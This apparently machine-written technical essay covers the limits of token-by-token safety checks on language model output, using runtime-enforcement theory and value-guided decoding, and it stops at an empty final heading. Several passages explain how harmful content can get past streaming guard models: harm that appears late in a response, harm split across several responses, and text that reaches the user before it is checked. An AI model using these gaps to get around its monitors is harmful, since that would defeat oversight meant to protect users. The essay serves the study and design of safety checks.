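# Irrevocable token selection and the limits of safety checks without look-ahead in language model decoding

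## How a language model commits to tokens and what a safety check sees

A large language model writes a response from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for computing the next. Developers often run a safety check during this process to keep harmful text out of responses. Many of these checks can use only the text so far, or that text plus one proposed token. Such a check can approve every step of a response that is harmful as a whole, or stop a response that would have ended harmlessly. Both errors result from generating the text one token at a time.

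### From probabilities to text

Strictly speaking, the model doesn't choose words. It takes a prefix, meaning the prompt and the part of the response generated so far, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary; a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. "All" gets a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. A separate procedure, decoding, picks one of the four and appends it to the prefix, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer prefix. The name for this loop is autoregressive generation. With x for the prompt and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is

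P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

Every factor depends on what stands to its left, and none depends directly on what will stand to its right.

All the responses a model could give form a tree. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) draws it with the prompt as the root, a prefix at each node, and branches that each add one token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion two-token openings, so no decoding method searches the whole tree. The methods differ mainly in which branches they drop and when.

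Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so in the example above it takes "all". Jurafsky and Martin call such a choice locally optimal, whether or not it looks best with hindsight. In a toy case with invented numbers, a response can open with "The" (probability .6) or "A" (.4). The most likely next token has probability .5 after "The" and .9 after "A". Greedy decoding takes "The" and produces a two-token text with probability .6 × .5 = .30, but starting with "A" would have led to .4 × .9 = .36. Neither step was a mistake given the information available at the time, yet the resulting text is less probable. A safety check that proceeds one token at a time has roughly the same problem, because choosing the token that looks safest at each step can lead to a less safe text.

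Beam search is the standard remedy for the probability version of the problem. It keeps a fixed number K of partial responses, extends each by every possible token, ranks the results by their accumulated probability, and keeps the best K. Xiao and Zhu give two to five as the usual range for K. With K = 2, beam search would keep both "The" and "A" and find the .36 response. It isn't guaranteed to find the most probable response, because one that starts with sufficiently improbable tokens still drops out before its more probable later tokens are counted. Because it ranks by probability alone, keeping more candidates doesn't make the output safer unless the ranking also accounts for safety. Beam search suits translation, where the source text tightly constrains the answer, but according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned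 it.

Those systems instead draw the next token at random according to its probability, so "the" would follow "So long and thanks for" about a third of the time. Plain sampling picks odd, rare tokens too often, so developers trim the distribution first. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. A third control, temperature, divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95, which is nearly greedy decoding.

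Because a language model samples its tokens, the same prompt run twice can produce one harmful continuation and one harmless one. So when a prefix contains nothing harmful yet, its safety is often still undecided. The prefix's safety value is the probability that it ends safely under the model that continues it.

### Why going forward is cheap

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks in which each position in the text uses information from all earlier positions through an operation called attention. In each layer of the network, attention uses two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. Both depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text does not change them. The software that runs the model therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

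Xiao and Zhu divide inference into two phases. In prefilling, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it computes one new key and value per layer for each new token and appends them to the cache. Adding a token to a thousand-token prefix therefore takes one pass over the new token, without reprocessing the prefix. The new token must still attend to everything in the cache, so generation slows as the response grows.

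The cache is built for appending, but the software can still undo tokens by removing their entries. If it drops the last ten, the model returns to the state it had ten tokens earlier, and only the computation spent on those ten is lost. Several trial continuations of one prefix can also share the prefix's stored entries, so each needs computation only for its own new tokens. This sharing makes it practical to examine possible continuations, although each new token still takes the usual amount of computation.

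### Two senses of "irrevocable"

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes each token as "irrevocably appended to the prefix" and treats this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive models, because the model itself cannot undo an early error. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) similarly states that "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated". Both descriptions are correct for ordinary decoding, since the standard loop appends tokens and never deletes them.

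These statements go too far as claims about what is possible, and the paper by Zhang and colleagues is itself a counterexample. They train a model to emit a special reset marker when its response has gone wrong, and the serving software discards everything up to the marker before it returns the text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a decoder for tool calls, the structured commands that a model sends to other software, that deletes tokens without the model's help, going back to the last acceptable point whenever a call breaks a rule. Speculative decoding, a popular way of speeding up generation, also discards tokens routinely. In the version that *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, a draft model proposes a block of tokens, the target model verifies them all in one pass, and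 only the stretch on which the two agree joins the prefix, along with one further token from the target model.

Commitment means adding a token to the prefix. The token then influences every later token while it remains there, but the system can still delete it. Release means sending text to the user. Changing the prefix or the cache can't undo what the user has already read.

Text can be in the model's prefix without having reached the user, and the reverse is also possible. A system that holds back a 200-token response until it is complete commits to all 200 tokens before releasing any. In the design of Zhang and colleagues, the rejected text stays in the model's context during the second attempt because it may help the model write a safer response. The user never receives the rejected text, but it still influences the response they do receive. A system could also delete from the prefix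 a sentence that is already on the user's screen, in which case the model would continue as if the sentence had never existed, although the user would still have it.

Streaming, the practice of sending text to the user while the model is still generating the rest, shortens the time between committing to a token and releasing it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Streaming API responses*, the service by default generates the entire output before sending it. Developers turn on streaming because waiting for a long answer is tedious. The same page warns that streaming makes moderation harder, since partial completions "may be more difficult to evaluate". With immediate streaming, the service sends each token moments after the model commits to it and cannot take it back, so the ability to delete tokens is of little use. Services differ in how much text they release before checking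 it.

### What later words do to earlier ones

Partial text is hard to evaluate because the end of a sentence can change the meaning of its beginning. "I can help with a murder" is alarming, but if the next token is "mystery", the sentence becomes an offer to help plot a novel. A check that acted at "murder" would do so before the model generated "mystery". *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on a safety classifier, lists similar false alarms from everyday language, such as "kill the lights" or "shoot" in talk about photography.

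Later text can also make a harmless opening harmful. "Start by offering to carry her shopping" is decent advice, but if the sentence continues "so that you can see where she keeps her purse", the same seven words become the first step of a theft. Rereading the opening would not have revealed the harm, because the opening didn't contain it. Lenin and colleagues describe a longer-range case in which the answer to a benign question about pesticide toxicity turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Harm that is recognisable only well after the start of a response is late-onset harm. A refusal at the start doesn't prevent it, since a response can decline in its first clause and supply the procedure in its second.

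Many prefixes fall between these cases. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. Whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. Other openings carry no information about harm. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point to words like "I", "The" and "This", which begin both harmful and harmless responses. Labelling such a word unsafe because it began a harmful response would teach a classifier something false.

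### What a check has to go on

The usual safety check is a guard model, a classifier that judges whether text is harmful and is separate from the model that writes the response. According to Lenin and colleagues, most production systems use one guard model to read the user's request before generation and another to read the response. Only the second has to handle unfinished text.

A greedy safety check scores the next token or the current prefix without examining possible continuations. *FreoStream* (2026) gives the general form for a guard that works during streaming. At step t, the guard receives the user's request, the earlier tokens of the response and the new token yₜ, and returns a label (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The input doesn't include tokens after yₜ because they haven't been generated yet. "Greedy" here describes only the check, not how the system chooses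 tokens. A greedy check can be used with highly random sampling, and a system that decodes greedily could in principle examine many continuations before committing to each token.

Checks also differ in when they run. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard by its schedule, the list of points at which the system calls it. For a response of 300 tokens in fifteen sentences, a token-level schedule means 300 calls, a sentence-level schedule fifteen, and a response-level schedule one. Token-level calls come early but often fall in the middle of a thought, as at "murder". Waiting for the end of the sentence settles that case but not the pesticide case, where the early sentences are complete and still innocent. A sentence-level check that reads only the prefix is therefore still greedy, because it can't account for later sentences. A response-level check sees the whole text,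 but it runs after the model has committed to every token, so it protects the user only if the system hasn't yet released any of the response.

What a check can do also depends on when it runs. A check that runs before commitment can reject a candidate token and let the decoding procedure choose another. *Nevermind* (2024) describes the crudest such filter, which sets the probability of listed words to zero, so a list that includes "murder" blocks the word even in a murder mystery. A check that runs after commitment but before release can still cause the text to be deleted or withheld. A check that runs after release can only stop further output.

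Lenin and colleagues identify two errors that streaming adds to a classifier's ordinary ones: stopping at a prefix that would have stayed safe, and stopping only after the user has the harmful text. The first is a kind of false intervention, which means changing or blocking a response that would have been safe if left alone. For a greedy check, reducing either error increases the other. Acting on weaker evidence catches more harm before release, but it also interrupts more safe responses, such as mystery novels.

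A safety check without look-ahead lacks information about where the prefix leads. Look-ahead supplies some of this information by generating or estimating continuations of a candidate token before the system commits to it. One sampled continuation is called a rollout, and a batch of rollouts from the same prefix gives a rough estimate of how often that prefix ends badly. Because rollouts reflect what the model is likely to write, they can miss rare bad endings.

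Developers have four broad ways to respond to the problem. They can score each token as it appears, as the streaming classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does with the labels safe, unsafe and potentially controversial. They can look ahead, as Kavumba and colleagues do by using rollouts to train a guard to forecast harm from a prefix. They can delete tokens after generating them, with either the decoder or the model triggering the deletion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model signals how many preceding tokens to delete. Or they can hold text until it passes a check, as Yu and colleagues do with a buffer that shows the user only verified sentences while the model writes the next one.

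## Theory of prefix checks and the harms they can stop in time

A version of this problem arose in computer security long before language models existed. An operating system can check each step of an untrusted program and halt the program before a forbidden step, but it has no information about what the program would do next. Research on runtime enforcement, the control of programs while they run, has established which rules this kind of monitoring can enforce. The results apply to language models if tokens are treated as program steps.

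### Bad prefixes

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that observe a running program and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. The monitor may use the whole history of the run. It may not use future steps, or other runs that the program could have produced instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. The rule must judge each run on its own. Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation may repair it. And every run that breaks the rule must do so within a finite number of steps. In symbols, if G is the set of permitted runs and σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of a run σ, then

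for every σ outside G there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by τ is outside G, for every continuation τ.

The stretch σ[..i] is a bad prefix. Computer scientists use "safety property" for any rule that some bad thing must never happen, whether or not the bad thing hurts anyone.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. He describes the monitor as a security automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and tracks its current state. This one needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it rejects any attempt to send. If the rule is instead that a seller must deliver after taking payment, the monitor can stop a paid seller from doing anything but deliver, but it can't make the delivery happen. No finite part of the run proves a violation, because a seller who hasn't delivered yet might still do so.

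A ban on a fixed string of text meets all three conditions. The bad prefix is the first one that contains the whole string, and later text cannot remove it. A ban on harmful responses often fails the condition that later text cannot repair a bad prefix. "Seawater will keep you alive for weeks" is dangerous if the response ends there, but harmless if it continues "according to a myth that has killed sailors". Because a run could end at any point, Schneider's monitor has to prohibit an unacceptable prefix even when a longer version would be fine. A check that can only stop the response therefore has to either cut off the sentence about the myth or let the dangerous version through.

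Even a guard model that judged every prefix perfectly would face this difficulty, because it comes from the form of the rule. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule that implies the one its designers want, but the stricter rule will forbid some acceptable runs. For a language model, this means false interventions, and in the extreme case the service refuses every request.

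### Editing instead of stopping

In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker asked what more a monitor could enforce if it could change a program's run as well as stop it. Their suppression automaton drops individual steps, their insertion automaton adds steps the program didn't take, and their edit automaton does both. In a language model service, suppression would mean dropping a token and insertion would mean adding text that the model didn't generate.

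Bauer and colleagues proved that even with these powers, an edit automaton enforces only safety properties, just like a monitor that stops the program, if it must pass every acceptable run through unchanged and in step with the program, and if the program might produce any sequence. Editing helps once the monitor has some information about which runs are possible. In one of their examples, every run ends with a stop marker. The monitor can then let an unacceptable stretch stand temporarily, because more must follow, and add the missing steps if the stop marker comes too early.

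Language models generate a marker at the end of a response, so a service can add missing text before the response closes. Suppose a rule requires any dose of a painkiller to come with the daily maximum. A service could stream the dose and, if the model generated the end marker without having stated the maximum, insert it. A monitor that could only stop the response would leave the user with the dose and no maximum, which the rule was meant to prevent.

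*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) drops the requirement that a monitor output each acceptable action before the program produces the next. The monitor must still output only acceptable runs and reproduce every acceptable run exactly, but it may do so late. An edit automaton can then suppress a questionable sequence and insert all of it once it has become acceptable. When all runs are finite, this method enforces every rule for which a computer can decide whether a given run complies, provided that doing nothing complies.

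Responses are finite because they have a maximum length, so a service that withholds each one until it is complete can enforce any rule about single responses that its classifier can decide. Such a service can handle the seawater sentence because the check reads it together with its ending. The requirement to release text as it is generated limits a streaming check, and dropping that requirement delays the output.

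A monitor can't hold back every kind of output. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, it can't pretend to send an email, wait for a reply, see what the program does with the reply and then decide whether to send the email. The same problem arises when a model calls outside software and needs the result before it can continue. Ordinary text needs no reply from the user halfway through, so a service can always hold it back.

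### How a local check can raise the risk

These theorems concern what a monitor can block. A decoder must also choose among tokens that all look acceptable, and a check that guides this choice can lead to more harm than using no check.

Consider a response of two tokens, with invented numbers. The model opens with A (probability .6) or B (.4). It then adds C, which completes a harmful pair with either opening, or D, which is always harmless. The probability of C is .7 after A and .1 after B. Without a check, the probability of a harmful response is

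.6 × .7 + .4 × .1 = .46.

Suppose the system now uses a greedy safety check that scores how harmful each opening looks by itself, and takes the opening with the lower score. If A scores .02 and B scores .05, the system always opens with A, and the risk rises to .70. Always opening with B would have lowered it to .10.

The scores may be perfectly accurate, but they measure how each opening looks, while the risk depends on where it leads (the safety value of A is .30 and that of B is .90). B could be an alarming word that mostly leads somewhere harmless, as "murder" does before "mystery", and A could be a bland word like "First". Making the check stricter doesn't help either. If it blocks only tokens that score above .10, both openings pass and the risk stays at .46. If it blocks tokens that score above .03, it stops B and the risk returns to .70.

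So far the check has covered only the opening. If it also evaluates the pair and detects the harm when the model proposes C, the system can set the probability of C to zero, which developers call masking. D is then the only token left, so the response is always harmless without the system having to take back A.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026), a company preprint, describes a filter for streamed text that works on this principle and places it in the tradition of security and edit automata. The filter's policy is a list of pairs of patterns. When a chunk of text would complete a pair, the filter withholds that chunk and ends the stream. Frost proves that it blocks at the same point as a full rescan of the text would. In the paper's harmless demonstration, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape". "Color" at the end of a chunk counts as a match, but the match lapses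 if the next chunk begins with "s" and turns the word into "colors". When "shape" later completes the pair, the filter blocks at once, even though the next chunk might have begun with "s" and undone that match too. Frost claims that the filter enforces the patterns exactly as written, but does not claim that it protects against paraphrase.

Masking fails if the check detects the harm one token late, after the model has selected C. The system can then delete C and generate again from A, but only if it hasn't released C yet.

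A can also be a dead end if every token available after it completes some harmful pair. The check then masks all of them, and nothing is left to generate. If the system can delete A, it can start again with B. Otherwise it has to stop, and the user gets a fragment. Usually the only harm is that the user doesn't get a full answer, but the fragment can itself be dangerous, like the dose without its maximum.

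Harm can also build up across a response when no single token is harmful. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each of which adds a little to what a reader can do. A check that scores each step separately may pass all ten, but if it scores the whole prefix, the score will cross the threshold at some step, say the eighth, so a bad prefix exists in the formal sense. Masking the eighth step or deleting the last token or sentence achieves little, because the prefix already contains seven steps and the reader may be able to guess the rest. The system would have to return to a point before the procedure began, or discard the response.

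The variants together show that irrevocability matters in two cases. When the check first detects the harm, the part of the response that the system can no longer withdraw may already be harmful, or it may have no acceptable continuation. If neither is true, the system can still reach a harmless response by masking or deleting tokens, however poor its earlier choices were. If the check never detects the harm, being able to delete tokens does not help, because nothing triggers the deletion, and the outcome depends on the choice between A and B.

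### How far ahead a decoder has to look

In the original example, looking one token past each opening would be enough to favour B. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, examined how far a decoder must look in general. They study how to find the right text rather than safe text, but the problem has a similar structure. They assume that training has made the model's next-token probabilities exactly correct, then ask whether a decoding method reaches the best possible result for a given goal, a property statisticians call consistency.

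Their look-ahead decoder lists every possible continuation of K tokens, finds the most probable one, keeps its first T tokens and repeats from there. When K and T are both one, this is greedy decoding. To score the output, they slide a window of N tokens along it and count the positions where the text in the window differs from the correct text. If N is the full length of the response, only a perfect match is scored as correct, and the best output is the most probable response.

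Leaving ties aside, Trauger and Tewari prove that the look-ahead decoder is optimal exactly when, at every step, the first T tokens of the most probable K-token continuation match the tokens in those positions of the best complete response. Whether this holds depends on the probabilities, and a larger K doesn't guarantee it. In a three-token example adapted and rounded from their proof, the responses 000, 011, 110 and 111 have probabilities .41, .10, .24 and .25. Greedy decoding opens with 0, which has a total probability of .51, and goes on to find 000, the most probable response. A decoder that looks two tokens ahead opens with 1, because 11 has a probability of .49 and 00 has only .41. But the .49 is split between 110 and 111, so the decoder ends with 111 at .25.

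An exhaustive search would avoid such mistakes, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the response. Trauger and Tewari consider a model that gives every token the same probability at every step. If a decoder leaves two branches from the same prefix unexamined, it can't rule out that one is more probable than the other and leads to a better response than any found so far. To exclude this possibility, it must look up at least Vᴸ − 1 probabilities, where V is the vocabulary size and L the response length. For a vocabulary of eight tokens and a response of eight tokens, that is about 16.8 million. A real model returns the probabilities of its whole vocabulary in one pass, which divides the count by roughly V, but the count still grows exponentially with length. The proof assumes that the decoder can only query the model and has no other information about its structure.

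Trauger and Tewari also measured how often look-ahead goes wrong on less extreme cases. They generated random Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one, with two to eight possible tokens and sequences of two to eight tokens. For each setting, they built 200 chains and found the best sequence by brute force. Even on short sequences with sharply peaked probabilities, look-ahead that kept one token at a time missed the best output about 10% of the time when the goal was to get each position right. It did better when the goal was to find the most probable whole sequence. These chains are far simpler than language, so the 10% isn't an estimate for any deployed model.

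A look-ahead of K tokens misses a harmful token that comes K + 1 tokens after the current prefix. The result about exponential computation applies less directly to safety, since a safety check needs only an acceptable response, not the best one. But finding out whether an acceptable response still exists can be hard too. Suppose the prefix states a logical formula with many true-or-false variables, and a response is acceptable only if it then assigns values that make the formula true. Checking a finished response is quick, but deciding whether the prefix can still lead to an acceptable one means deciding whether the formula has any solution, and no known method for this avoids exponential time in the worst case.

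Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved a related limit on the models themselves. For some distributions over texts, a computer can quickly calculate the relative weight of any complete text, but no autoregressive model with a realistic amount of computation per token, meaning an amount that grows only polynomially with the length of the text, can give the correct next-token probabilities. This holds even if the number of parameters also grows polynomially with the length of the text. The proof assumes that problems like the formula puzzle have no efficient solution even with a polynomial amount of stored information, which is unproven but widely believed in complexity theory.

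Rules simple enough for a small automaton to track avoid this difficulty, because the system can work out the dead ends in advance. Papay and Klinger (2026) do this in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* for a different purpose, making a model include required words. Beam search ranks partial responses only by the tokens they already contain, so it tends to use the common required words early and leave the rare ones for last, even when the opposite order would give a more probable text. Papay and Klinger correct for this by giving each state of the automaton a penalty that estimates how improbable the remaining required words are. The penalty is infinite if no acceptable ending is reachable from that state.

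If this method were applied to safety, an infinite cost would mark a dead end, and the system could reject a token that leads there without generating any continuations. This would be enough to choose B in the version of the example where A is a dead end, but not in the original version, where D is available after both openings. A and B would look equally good there because the costs come from how common each token is overall, not from its probability after a particular prefix. The number of states can also double with each added requirement, and no one has a small automaton for harmful meaning.

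All these hardness results are worst-case results, showing that for some distributions or prefixes, no fast method works. The examples in the proofs are very different from ordinary text. One is a model that gives every token the same probability, which would write gibberish, and another is a prompt containing a logic puzzle built to be unsolvable, which few users would submit. An approximate answer may also be enough. A hundred rollouts from A would estimate its .70 risk with a standard error of about .05, however large the tree of possible responses. The theorems don't establish how often a harmful response can be recognised early, or how often a prefix that still looks harmless is already a dead end. Both rates have to be measured on real text.

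### Harm spread over several responses

Look-ahead within a single response cannot detect some harms. Suppose a user receives A in one response and C in another, and combines them. Neither response contains the harmful pair, and every rollout from either prefix ends safely, no matter how many the system samples or how long they run.

Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce all of their rules at once, so a service can easily add one check to another. But because each rule must judge each run on its own, guaranteeing that each response is harmless doesn't guarantee that the responses are harmless together.

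Whether a monitor can detect the combination depends on what it treats as a run. If both responses belong to one conversation, the service can check the whole conversation, and C then completes a bad prefix that began in the earlier response. This check requires memory rather than look-ahead. Looking ahead from A would still reveal little, because what follows depends on the user's next request. If the pieces come from separate accounts or from different companies' models, no single monitor has the combined text. The argument is purely formal and does not show how often people assemble harmful material this way.

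Other rules can't be checked by looking at a single run, however long. Schneider's example is information flow, because whether a run leaks a secret depends on what the program would have done had the secret been different. Suppose a company tells its assistant not to reveal who its customers are. The assistant replies "Sorry, I can't help with that" to questions about customers and "I'm afraid I can't help with that" to questions about anyone else. Neither reply reveals anything by itself, but a user who tries the names of a few known customers will soon notice the pattern. A monitor can't prevent such patterns directly, but it can enforce a stricter rule, such as one fixed reply to every question about a named person. The assistant will then also refuse harmless questions about public figures.

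## Theory of expected safety and scoring a token by what is likely to follow

In the earlier example, a greedy safety check chose opening A over opening B because A looked safer, although responses that began with A ended in harm far more often. A check that scored each opening by how responses beginning with it tend to end would have chosen B, while still selecting one token at a time and never taking one back.

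### The safety value of a prefix

Let r be 1 if the finished response is safe and 0 if it is harmful. With x for the prompt and y₁ … yₜ for the tokens so far, the safety value of the prefix is

V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = P(r = 1 | x, y₁ … yₜ),

assuming that the model itself writes the rest. In the example, the value is .30 after A (which has probability .6) and .90 after B (.4), because those are the chances that the harmless D follows instead of C, which completes a harmful pair. Before the first token it is .6 × .30 + .4 × .90 = .54, which agrees with the .46 risk of running the model without a check. A finished response has a value of 0 or 1, and these values average correctly too: after A, .7 × 0 + .3 × 1 = .30.

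For any model and prompt, the value of a prefix equals the average value one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities. This makes the value a martingale when tokens are sampled from the model. A single token can change it a lot, as A and B do, but the average change is zero.

The value averages over every continuation to the end of the response, so it includes the look-ahead that a greedy check lacks. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that multiplies each token's probability by its value and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example, A gets .6 × .30 = .18 and B gets .4 × .90 = .36, so the system opens with A a third of the time. C then gets a weight of zero after either opening. The output is AD a third of the time and BD two thirds of the time, exactly the proportions in which the unchecked model produces its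 safe responses. So a greedy check is weak because of how it scores tokens, and choosing one token at a time does no harm if the score is right.

The rule can also require much less sampling than generating whole responses and discarding the harmful ones, which gives the same output distribution. Suppose that at each of twenty steps, half the probability goes to tokens that make the response harmful. Generating whole responses until one passes takes about a million attempts on average, while the token-by-token rule needs about two attempts per token. However, computing the exact value is usually intractable, as Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge.

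For short responses, researchers can put a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models from 2024 on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, none of the models gave a harmful response. The researchers then built a tree of the most probable continuations of each request, labelled the ends of the branches with an automatic judge, and added up the probability of the harmful ones. The total was .004 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and .211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a difference that greedy decoding does not reveal because it follows only one branch. The tree omits improbable branches and counts their probability as unknown, so the true figure over the same number of tokens can be higher but not lower, provided the judge's labels are right.

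### Reweighting, adding and filtering

Several decoding methods use or approximate the Gibbs policy, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV) and then rescales. A larger λ favours high-value tokens more strongly. With λ = 2, the probability of opening with A falls from .60 to .31, and if the system also reweights the second token, the risk falls from .46 to about .085. The risk never reaches zero, because the policy only makes bad tokens less likely. The policy also shifts probabilities wherever candidate tokens differ in value, even within a response that would have been safe anyway.

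ARGS, which stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, adds where the Gibbs policy multiplies. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most probable tokens and give each token v the score

s(v) = LM(v | prefix) + w × R(prefix, v),

where LM is the language model's output for the token, w is a weight, and R comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. The greedy version of ARGS takes the token with the highest score, and another version samples according to the scores.

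If V replaces R and LM is the token's probability, a weight of 1 gives A a score of .9 and B a score of 1.3. The system selects B and then D, so every response is safe. But with a weight of .2, A scores higher than B, .66 to .58, and C then scores higher than D, .70 to .50, so every response is harmful. The first choice switches between A and B at a weight of one third. An additive score can also favour very unlikely text. At a weight of 1, a token with probability .01 and value .95 would score higher than A, which is one reason to consider only the k most probable tokens.

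The reward model in ARGS scores an unfinished text as if it were finished, rather than estimating V, because Khanov and colleagues trained it on pairs of complete responses and then applied it to prefixes. It is therefore a greedy check. In their 2024 experiments with LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, although they used the same reward model to guide the decoding and to score the results. When they increased the weight on the reward beyond a certain point, the average reward fell again. They suspect that a heavy weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the response as a whole. This would be another form of the problem with A and B.

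Value-filtered decoding replaces both kinds of adjustment with a cut-off. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, remove every candidate token whose value is below a threshold c and rescale the probabilities of the others:

π_c(yₜ | prefix) = π(yₜ | prefix) / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

Here π is the model's original probability, V is the value after yₜ is added to the prefix, and Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Einbinder and colleagues prove that this rule stays closest to the original probabilities among all rules that never pick a token with a value below c.

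With c = .5, the filter rejects A, so the system always opens with B. If it filters only the opening, the probability of a safe response rises from .54 to .90. If it also filters the second token, it rejects C as well, and every response is safe. In both cases it blocks the safe response AD, which accounts for .18 of the original .54, or one third of the responses that would have been safe without the filter.

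### What the threshold guarantees

Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the values are exact, filtering never lowers the expected safety of the response to any prompt. Removing the lowest values from an average cannot lower it, so one filtered step followed by ordinary sampling is at least as safe as no filtering. Working backwards from the last token, they extend this result to a filter that runs at every step. A corollary is the safety floor, which guarantees that the probability of a safe ending is at least c from any prefix the filter has let through.

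With exact values, the filter does much better than this floor. The value of a prefix is an average, so at least one next token has a value at least as high as the prefix's, and the filter can always continue from a prefix it has accepted. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so with any threshold above zero, the last token passes only if the response is safe. Every response is therefore safe, as long as some opening token passes. In the example, a threshold of .2 would let both openings through, reject C after either, and leave every safe response unchanged.

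The conflict between ensuring safety and avoiding false interventions arises mostly because the values are estimates, and it would be small with perfect information. A low threshold can also let the system reach a prefix from which almost every continuation is harmful. Acceptable tokens may then be rare and fit poorly with the text so far.

A second theorem limits false interventions. Let p be the value before the first token. Among the responses to a prompt that would have been safe without the filter, the share whose value falls below c at any point is at most

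c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p.

In the example, with c = .5, the bound is 1 × .46/.54, or about .85, compared with an actual share of one third. The bound is more useful when harm is rare. For a collection of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average the second factor over the safe responses, which simplifies to the overall ratio of harmful to safe responses. If 86% of a model's responses are safe, a threshold of .5 disrupts at most 16% of the safe ones, and a threshold of .2 disrupts at most 4%.

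The proof needs a quantity that is a martingale among the safe responses alone, and V isn't one. Of the safe responses in the example, a third begin with A and two thirds with B, so the first token raises V from .54 to an average of .70. Einbinder and colleagues use

S = (1 − V) / V × p / (1 − p)

instead, which measures how much more often a prefix occurs in harmful responses than in safe ones. S starts at 1. It is 2.74 after A and .13 after B, and among the safe responses these average to 1 again. When V falls below c, S rises above a corresponding level.

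Ville's inequality limits how often that can happen. If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with one pound and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding ten pounds. If the gambler could borrow, that chance might be close to 100%, with a small chance of an enormous debt. *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, a 2024 paper, applies the inequality to controlled physical systems and also stresses that the quantity must not become negative. S is never negative because it is a ratio of probabilities. The inequality covers the whole response at once, so the bound on false interventions doesn't grow with the number of tokens.

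### When the value is only an estimate

In practice, developers train a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished response will be safe. Even small errors in this estimate can build up. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model picks the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε when the latest letter is *a*, and exact otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the rule that multiplies probabilities by values picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, this adds about 24 extra *a*'s, or 1.5 standard deviations. No response contains *c*, so every response is still acceptable, but the mix of responses drifts further from the correct one as the text gets longer.

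An estimate that lags one token behind does more damage. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it gives every candidate for the next token the same score, which leaves the model's sampling unchanged. In the example with A and B, both openings would score .54, so no rule based on the score could choose between them.

An error in an estimate affects the threshold filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. If every estimate is within .1 of the true value and c = .5, the filter makes the same choices as before, because no value in the example is that close to .5. Einbinder and colleagues calculate that under the Gibbs policy, an error of this size can shift up to about 10% of the probability between tokens when λ is 2, and 46% when λ is 10. But a filter does badly when values cluster around the threshold. With c = .35, an estimate of .40 for A instead of .30 would let A back in, and the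 system would open with it 60% of the time.

Estimation also undermines the theorems, because the expected estimate after the next token need not equal the current one. S is then no longer a martingale, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on false interventions with conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. They let the unfiltered model generate responses, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimated value that each reaches. They then set the threshold as high as they can without too many of these minimums falling below it. With 860 safe responses and a target rate of α = 5%, at most 42 may fall below. The probability that the filter interferes with a new safe response is then at most 5%, however poor the estimates are.

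This guarantee requires the new prompts and responses to resemble the calibration examples statistically, and they may not if the service gains a different group of users or comes under attack. It also holds only on average, so safe responses about medicine could be interrupted far more often than safe responses about cooking. Finally, it covers only false interventions, so a classifier that gave every prefix the same value would satisfy it without preventing any harm.

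### When no token passes

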